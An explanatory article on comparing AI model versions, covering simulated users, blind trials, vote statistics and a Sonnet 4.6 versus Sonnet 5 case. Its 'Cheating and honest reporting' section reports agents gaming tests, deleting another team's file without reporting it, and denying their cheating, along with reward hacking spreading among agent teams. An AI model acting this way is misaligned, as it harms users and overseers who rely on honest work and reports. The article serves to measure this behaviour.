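Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, went further and separated people's ability to solve problems alone from their ability to solve them with AI. They used item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for models and benchmarks. In simplified form, the chance that person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

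$$\text{alone: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-d_j)}} \qquad \text{with model } m\text{: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\kappa_i+a_m-d_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is solo ability, $\kappa_i$ is collaborative ability, $d_j$ is difficulty and $a_m$ is what the model contributes. Two people with the same $\theta$ can have very different values of $\kappa$. Comparing $a_m$ for an old and a new version would then show what the upgrade added after allowing for who used it and which questions they got.

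Riedl and Weidmann report that, in data from 667 people, GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. The weaker model thus provided most of the benefit. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that treating the two abilities as separate predicted the data better than treating them as one, by about five standard errors. People who gained more from AI on questions it could solve alone also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80), which wouldn't be expected if they were just copying its answers.

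People who were better at working out what others know and adapting to it had higher collaborative ability, but this skill didn't predict how well they did alone. A model version that asks for missing details might therefore most help the people who are worst at supplying them. A test on AI researchers, who know what a model needs to be told, could miss that benefit entirely.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

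A simulated user can invalidate a test of clarifying questions by volunteering the answers before the agent asks. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that if the simulated user leaks information, invents facts or stops early, the agent no longer faces the intended task, even if its score stays the same. In the Mei Davis task, if the simulated customer stated all her preferences in her first message, the agent that guesses and the agent that asks would be equally likely to succeed.

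Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how common such differences are. They had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8%.

The simulated users were too helpful and too polite. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, while 49% were polite, compared with 15.3%. To turn such differences into a score, the researchers compared the simulated rate $M$ with the human rate $H$ using

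$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

which gives 100 for identical rates and 48 for GPT-4o's politeness. They then combined scores for behaviour, task results and ratings of the conversation. The best simulated user scored 76.0 overall, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing users. A prompt based on these findings made some of GPT-5 mini's behaviour more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

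Training a model on real users' messages may not solve the problem either, and a drop in assistants' scores doesn't prove that the simulated users are more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that simulated users trained this way substantially lowered assistants' measured performance, apparently by exposing weaknesses that more cooperative simulated users had hidden. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found lower success rates with four specialised models, but they thought these models were bad at following complicated role-playing instructions.

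Another problem was that the automatic grade was a poor substitute for asking people how useful they found the agent. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Both judgments may be right by their own standards, since a refund that breaks the shop's rules will probably please the customer but not the shop.

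Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated user. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated user to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A tester who updated the simulated user along with the agent could mistake the effect of the new simulated user for an improvement in the agent.

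They also gave people 18 of the tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. On tasks that GPT-4o had never solved in five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks that it had solved in three of five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the rise on the hardest tasks is expected, because the agent had been unlucky on some of the tasks chosen, but luck is a poor explanation for the fall on the moderate ones. These errors largely cancelled out in the average success rate, which was 45.2% with people and 50% in the simulation, where the choice of tasks had fixed it. An average can therefore look accurate even when the errors on individual tasks are large.

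The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the simulation was also less accurate. A company whose customers speak differently from the simulated user could choose the wrong version of the agent.

Some of these errors would cancel out in a comparison of two versions, unless the simulated user treats the versions differently. Existing checks may miss this difference in treatment. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as dropping the user's requirements, pursuing a different goal or stopping too soon. Checks from three earlier studies caught only five or six of them. None detected when the simulated user favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' ranking. Simulated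 users who approved broken work even got higher combined scores on these checks than normal ones.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own set of checks caught all ten faults, but this is less impressive because they designed the checks after finding these gaps. When they compared six simulated users with 351 real sessions, one simulated user best reproduced the ranking of agents and a different one behaved most like the real users. The best simulated user for finding out which version is better may therefore differ from the best one for predicting how people will react.

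Data from real people can improve the simulation. *ChatBench* collected 7,336 conversations in which people used one of two models to answer exam questions. The models' accuracy alone did not predict how accurately people answered with their help. After the researchers trained a simulated user on some of the conversations, the correlation between its predictions and people's accuracy on new questions rose by more than 20 points. Simulated users can then cover many tasks cheaply, while people repeat a smaller selection to check whether the ranking holds.

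### Cheating and honest reporting

Some dispositions can be tested without a simulated user. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, or satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported the scores for Claude and the two worst models in the table.

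| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

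Astra's low rate can be consistent with testers' complaints that it abandoned tasks and wrote summaries they couldn't follow. An agent that stops halfway and describes its progress badly hasn't necessarily cheated, so a test of cheating shouldn't count this behavior, even though it can look like hiding failures to the person relying on the work. To test for hidden failures, Gray Swan would have to make a step fail and check whether the agent's report mentioned it.

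Models can also cheat without reporting it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A model that cheats and discloses it does much less harm than one that cheats equally often and denies it, because the user knows to redo the work.

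An average can hide a serious weakness as well. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%, but someone whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating in about one run in five. Even if the risk were the same in every scenario, a person who gave the model 100 tasks would have about a 55% chance of seeing it cheat at least once ($1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$).

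The setting can greatly change how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A user who runs a team of agents could therefore see much more cheating than a test of single agents would suggest.

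Finally, a test can count only the cheating it detects, and both people and language models make mistakes when they inspect an agent's work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can reliably detect whether an agent used one. This makes the count more accurate for planted shortcuts, but an agent might still find one that nobody planted.

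Gray Swan's figures are still useful. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be a quirk of a few scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. But a low cheating rate doesn't measure qualities such as sycophancy either, which the tracker tests separately.

### Finding qualities that nobody thought to test

All these tests start from a quality that someone has already named. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) started instead with pairs of answers and looked for the differences that users notice. They called these differences "vibes" and defined each as a scale, such as formal to friendly.

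First, a language model reads a sample of answers from both models and proposes scales on which they differ. Two other language models then compare each pair of answers on each scale, giving 1 if model A is higher, −1 if model B is higher and 0 if they are about equal. Dunlap and colleagues dropped any scale on which the judges hardly agreed. They also dropped scales that barely separated the models, using the average

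$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} v(p)$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts and $v(p)$ is the score on prompt $p$. If one model is friendlier on 60 of 100 prompts, less friendly on 15 and equal on 25, the average is 0.45. The system then looks for new scales that explain the pairs it still can't tell apart. A final calculation uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote each answer and which answer the user preferred.

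For Llama 3 and GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, these predictions correctly identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but which answer users preferred only 61% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time for both. The models had recognisable styles, with Llama's answers friendlier and funnier, but those styles explained only a little of users' preferences.

The method can also miss important qualities. Dunlap and colleagues compared its findings with differences that people had noticed between human and ChatGPT answers. It found most of them but missed that ChatGPT took questions too literally and sometimes made up facts. The researchers suspected that the language model proposing the scales had the same weaknesses and so couldn't recognise them. When comparing two versions of a model, the method would be good at finding changes in tone and format, but people would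 still have to look for invented facts and misunderstood requests. The method would also have to compare whole sessions to find habits such as stopping early.

### Checking that a disposition score predicts what users think

A disposition score is useful for choosing a version only if real users prefer versions that score higher, and for reasons other than greater capability. Stronger models may also ask better questions and report failures more accurately, in which case the score would add little to an ordinary benchmark. The way to check is to correlate users' ratings $U$ with the disposition score $S$ while holding capability $C$ constant:

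$$r_{US \cdot C} = \frac{r_{US} - r_{UC}\,r_{SC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{UC}^2)(1-r_{SC}^2)}}$$

Suppose that ratings correlate at 0.6 with a disposition score and at 0.8 with capability, and that the disposition score correlates at 0.7 with capability (invented figures). Holding capability constant reduces the correlation between ratings and disposition from 0.6 to 0.09. The number of models limits this kind of check, however many people rate them. With the 20 models in Gray Swan's cheating test, a correlation that controls for capability would have to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant.

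An experiment with one model would give clearer evidence. Researchers could run the same weights with two sets of instructions, one of which makes the model ask about missing details more reliably, and confirm the difference with a disposition test. They would then randomly assign people to one of the two settings for their normal work, without telling them which. Since the weights are identical, a difference in users' ratings couldn't come from a more capable model. CollabLLM comes fairly close to this, because its training changed how a model conversed, but that training could also have improved the model's work in other ways.

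People should rate the work only after they have used it, because by then a false report of success is more likely to have come to light. The researchers should also record how long the work took and how much of it people had to redo. If a setting raises ratings but leads to more rework, the disposition test is measuring something that people like but that doesn't help them. If neither ratings nor results change, developers could train a model to score higher on the test without making it more useful.

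## Comparing two versions on your own work

A team deciding whether to switch to a new version needs to know whether its own people do their work better with it, rather than how well it suits people in general. It can find out by running both versions for a few weeks on work it has to do anyway.

### Fixing everything except the version

The team first records the exact model versions, the harness and its version, the reasoning effort, the tools and the operating system. Changing the effort setting alone can affect scores as much as an upgrade. When the financial-services company SEI (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in different modes, the model's score ranged from 87% at low effort to 97% at high effort. A team that ran the old version at low effort and the new one at high effort could mistake a ten-point gain from the effort setting for an improvement in the model.

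GitHub took similar care when it compared its Copilot harness with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It gave each harness the same model, tasks, effort setting and limit on how much text the model could take in. The harnesses solved about the same number of tasks, with differences no larger than the variation between runs. But on its smaller benchmarks, GitHub reported the best of five runs, which favours systems with erratic results, so the average would have been fairer.

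If a setting changes without anyone noticing, results usually shift partway through the trial. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), a guide to testing coding agents, gives the example of a task that an agent passes 90% of the time on Monday and 50% on Friday. A team that logs its settings can check for an update before blaming the model. If both versions get worse on the same day, the cause is probably something they share.

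### Drawing the tasks by lot

The team should draw tasks at random from its recent work, such as unstarted tickets opened in the past month, before either version has attempted any. People who pick tasks by hand tend to pick ones where the old version failed. Suppose the old version succeeds half the time on every task, and someone tries the new version only on tasks the old one failed. A new version that is no better will solve about half of them and look like a great improvement. Giving the old version a second try would reveal the mistake, because it would also solve about half.

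Goedecke points out that many strong models fail particular trick questions, so favourite puzzles are a poor substitute for real work. He often gives an agent the same task he is working on, because someone who hasn't engaged with a problem can't tell whether a solution is good. Engaging with each problem makes testing slow, but people working on real tickets have to do it anyway.

### Assigning the versions and hiding their names

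The team should randomly assign a version to each task, because people might otherwise save the new version for the hardest tasks. Before each assignment, people can estimate how long the task will take, so that the team can check whether they are following the assignments. If the estimates average 90 minutes for tasks done with the new version and 60 for the rest, people have probably been overriding the assignments.

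The harness should show a neutral label instead of the model's name. "Blue" could be the old version for one person and the new version for another. The code editor Windsurf offers something similar. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) describes two agents with hidden names working on the same request in a programmer's own code, after which the programmer votes for one.

Speed can still influence the vote. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports that in 40,000 votes from one week, the small Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro, and some low-effort settings beat higher ones. Users could vote as soon as the first answer was good enough, and they often did. To hide speed, the harness has to hold back the faster answer until the slower one is ready. The vote then reflects quality alone, but speed also helps people at work, so the team should measure it separately.

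A model's style is harder to hide than its name, and someone who has used the old version every day may recognise it within a paragraph. In the short stories that *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared, GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. Before revealing the names, the team should ask everyone which label they think was the new version. If about half guess right, the names stayed hidden, but if 80% do, the votes may partly reflect what people expected of a new model.

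Throwing out the votes of everyone who guessed right could remove honest votes for the better version, since someone who liked an answer may have guessed for that reason that it came from the newer model. It's safer to rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on recognising a style. For example, a program can put all the code into the same layout, and then a colleague who never saw the conversation can judge the finished work. Instructing both versions to write in one fixed style would also hide which is which, but it would remove a difference that people may care about.

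The team can also sometimes compare a version with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does in its tests. Participants should know in advance that this may happen. If they favour the version on the left even when the two are identical, the real comparisons probably have the same bias.

### Recording results as well as opinions

For each task, the team records whether a reviewer accepted the work, how many minutes the user actively spent, how often the user had to correct the model, what the AI cost, and a short rating from the user. The team collects ratings after each task because if people gave them only at the end, a recent failure might outweigh three good weeks.

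The measure of quality has to leave room for improvement. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week, so a better model could add at most 5.5 percentage points. In a sample of requests, about 95% were merged by the same person who opened them. A team using this measure would find both versions near the top, whichever was better. The team would learn more from a reviewer who sends back one task in five.

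Language models can review work cheaply but may misjudge a new version. In the study of short stories, an automatic judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while human readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge that was calibrated on four older models but badly overrated two newer ones. People should therefore regrade a random sample of each version's work. If they disagree with the judge more often about one version than the other, the judge's comparison of the two is unreliable.

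Active time is a better measure than elapsed time because time records become unreliable when people run several agents at once, as Becker and colleagues found. Task times that add up to more than someone's working day are a warning sign. Costs should come from the bill, because a price list doesn't show how many tokens a version will use.

### Adapting the prompts and setting the rule

Instructions that people wrote for the old version may hold the new one back. Before the trial starts, people should spend a week or two with both versions and revise the instructions for each. Otherwise, the new version's results may improve from week to week while the old version's stay level.

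Added instructions can reverse a ranking. Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a Java upgrade. Astra scored 93% with or without a set of migration instructions. Sonnet scored 76% without them, but with them it scored 97% at less than a fifth of Astra's cost. A team that already has good instructions may gain little from a stronger model.

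The last step before the trial is to write down what result would justify switching and when the trial will end. Otherwise people can choose the result they like. With five unrelated measures and a 5% threshold for each, two equally good versions would differ "significantly" on at least one measure about 23% of the time ($1 - 0.95^5$). *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can correct for testing several measures at once.

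Choosing which of several sets of runs to report causes the same problem. The developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) ran each task in their benchmark three times. Fable 5.1 completed about 95% of tasks in preliminary runs but did worse in the official run. The developers ranked it by the official run, but anyone free to choose afterwards could have reported the higher figure.

### How many votes a preference needs

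If people truly prefer the new version with probability $p$, the number of independent votes that gives an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a 60% preference, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 votes. Detecting a 70% preference takes 47 votes, and detecting a 55% preference takes about 780. If 30% of people answer "no difference", the team must collect about 277 answers to get 194 votes.

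*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) suggests estimating the preference from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one example, a 56% preference among 50 voters leads to a target of 731 votes for a 90% chance of detecting it. But with only 50 votes, the true preference could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. A team would do better to work out how large a preference would change its decision, then collect enough votes to detect it.

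Votes by the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes one version's manner will tend to vote for it again. If $n$ votes come from people who each cast $m$, and two votes by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the votes are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten people, 20 votes each and a correlation of 0.1, 200 votes are worth 69. More votes from the same ten people can't solve the problem, because their total value can never exceed 10/0.1 = 100. With 29 people casting 20 votes each, the total is worth 200.

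In the study of short stories, seven readers cast 140 votes on 20 pairs of stories and preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o 60% of the time. Treating the votes as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 68%, which suggests a real preference. Allowing for repeated votes by the same readers and on the same stories gives a wider interval of 43% to 78%, about as wide as 32 independent votes would give.

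Repeating a task has a similar effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran coding tasks 13 times each. The denominator of the fraction above ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, 13 runs of a task gave little more information than one.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has 200 programmers, and a new version of the model they use scores six points higher than the old one on a public coding benchmark. Each programmer does ten tickets, five with each version, with the versions labelled only by colour. At the end, each programmer votes once for the colour they found more useful.

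The company decides in advance to switch if three conditions hold. The confidence interval for the saving in active time must lie entirely above 5%, the interval for accepted work must exclude a drop of more than five points, and the interval for preference must exclude values below 40%.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Difference or preference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 61 | 67 | +6 points |
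| Blind votes | 96 | 104 | 52% prefer the new version (45% to 59%) |
| Typical active time per task | 60 minutes | 52 minutes | −13% (−19% to −7%) |
| Corrections per task | 1.4 | 1.8 | +0.4 (+0.2 to +0.6) |
| Work accepted at review | 81% | 80% | −1 point (−4.5 to +2.5) |
| AI cost per task | \$1.90 | \$2.60 | +\$0.70 (+\$0.50 to +\$0.90) |

To avoid treating one person's tasks as independent, the company first calculates each programmer's own difference between the versions. If the 200 differences have an average of $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the interval is

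$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{200}}$$

For corrections, $s$ is 1.2, which gives 0.4 ± 0.17. For time, the company does the calculation on logarithms, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and converts the result to percentages.

All three conditions hold, so the company switches. The extra corrections don't cancel the time saving, because active time already includes the minutes people spent making them. They may explain why people who worked faster didn't clearly prefer the new version. They could also mean that the new version makes more mistakes, some of which reviewers missed, so the company should check the accepted work again after a few months. The higher AI cost matters less, because even a 7% saving is about four minutes, worth \$4 if a programmer's time costs \$60 an hour.

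The benchmark score and measured productivity both rose with the new version, but it is unknown whether perceived usefulness did. The votes make a 60% preference for the new version unlikely, but they are consistent with a mild preference for either version, so they don't show that people are indifferent. If the true split were even, the company would need about 860 independent votes for an 80% chance of showing that it lies between 45% and 55%.

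A company that cared more about its programmers' opinions could have required a clear majority for the new version, and would then have kept the old one. Either rule is reasonable. But without a written rule, supporters of the upgrade could have pointed to the time saved and opponents to the corrections.

A team of 20 would learn much less. If its votes split evenly, the interval would run from 28% to 72%. With the same average time saving and variation between people, the interval for time would run from 31% faster to 10% slower. Unless the change is very large, such a team would do better to extend the trial or choose on price.

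### Microsoft's comparison of Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5

Claude Sonnet 5 became available in GitHub Copilot on 30 June 2026. Anthropic described it as a substantial improvement over Sonnet 4.6 in areas such as reasoning, coding and tool use, and GitHub (2026) reported strong results from its own tests. Six days later, Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) described 150 runs comparing the two versions in Copilot. Each version attempted 15 scenarios five times each. Twelve scenarios involved designing software architecture, and three involved upgrading projects built with the SharePoint Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for extending SharePoint sites.

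| Result | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input / output tokens | \$3 / \$15 | \$2 / \$10 |
| Architecture: attempted the right task | 75% | 75% |
| Architecture: followed established patterns | 90% | 78% |
| Architecture: average cost per run | \$0.54 | \$0.47 |
| Upgrades: attempted the right task | 60% | 100% |
| Upgrades: configuration correct | 0% | 0% |
| Upgrades: average cost per run | \$0.55 | \$2.01 |

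Sonnet 5 cost a third less per token than Sonnet 4.6, but at the median it used 12 times as many tokens on architecture and 10 times as many on upgrades. One run used 47 times the typical amount. Sonnet 5's lower average cost on architecture seems to contradict this, because a one-third discount makes up for only 1.5 times as many tokens of the same kind. But both figures could be right, because a few expensive runs can raise Sonnet 4.6's average without affecting its median, and input that a model rereads from a cache costs a tenth as much as new input.

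Microsoft followed several of the steps above. It named both versions, used the same harness, operating system and prompts, repeated every run, calculated costs from the tokens actually used, and reported the two kinds of work separately. An overall average would have hidden that Sonnet 5 did worse on one kind and better on the other.

Waldek Mastykarz, who wrote the article, told a reader that he had left each version at its default reasoning effort. The extra tokens could therefore come partly from a setting that users can change. The reader also suggested that Sonnet 5 might need different prompts or a different harness, and six days was little time to test that.

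No programmers worked with either version, so the comparison has no data on active time, corrections, ratings or blind votes. A language model judged the output. Microsoft had calibrated the model for consistency but published no comparison of its verdicts with human verdicts on these runs, and no confidence intervals or decision rule.

Some of the differences are weaker than they look. In the clearest architecture example, Sonnet 4.6 followed established patterns in four of five runs and Sonnet 5 in one. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 21% of the time. On upgrades, Sonnet 4.6 scored 60%, failing six of 15 runs. Five of those failures apparently came from one scenario, where it kept installing version 1.22.1 of the framework instead of the 1.22.0 the user had requested. The two models scored almost the same on the other two upgrades. Sonnet 5 scored 100% but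 still didn't finish the upgrades, because neither model ever got the configuration right. Microsoft blamed missing documentation, which a newer model can't fix.

Repeated runs showed how erratic Sonnet 5 could be. On the same prompt, it used 16,000 tokens in one run and 6.6 million in another. But five runs of one upgrade provide little information about other upgrades. If Microsoft had given each version 75 different tasks instead of 15 tasks five times each, it would have learned less about erratic behaviour and more about which version to choose.
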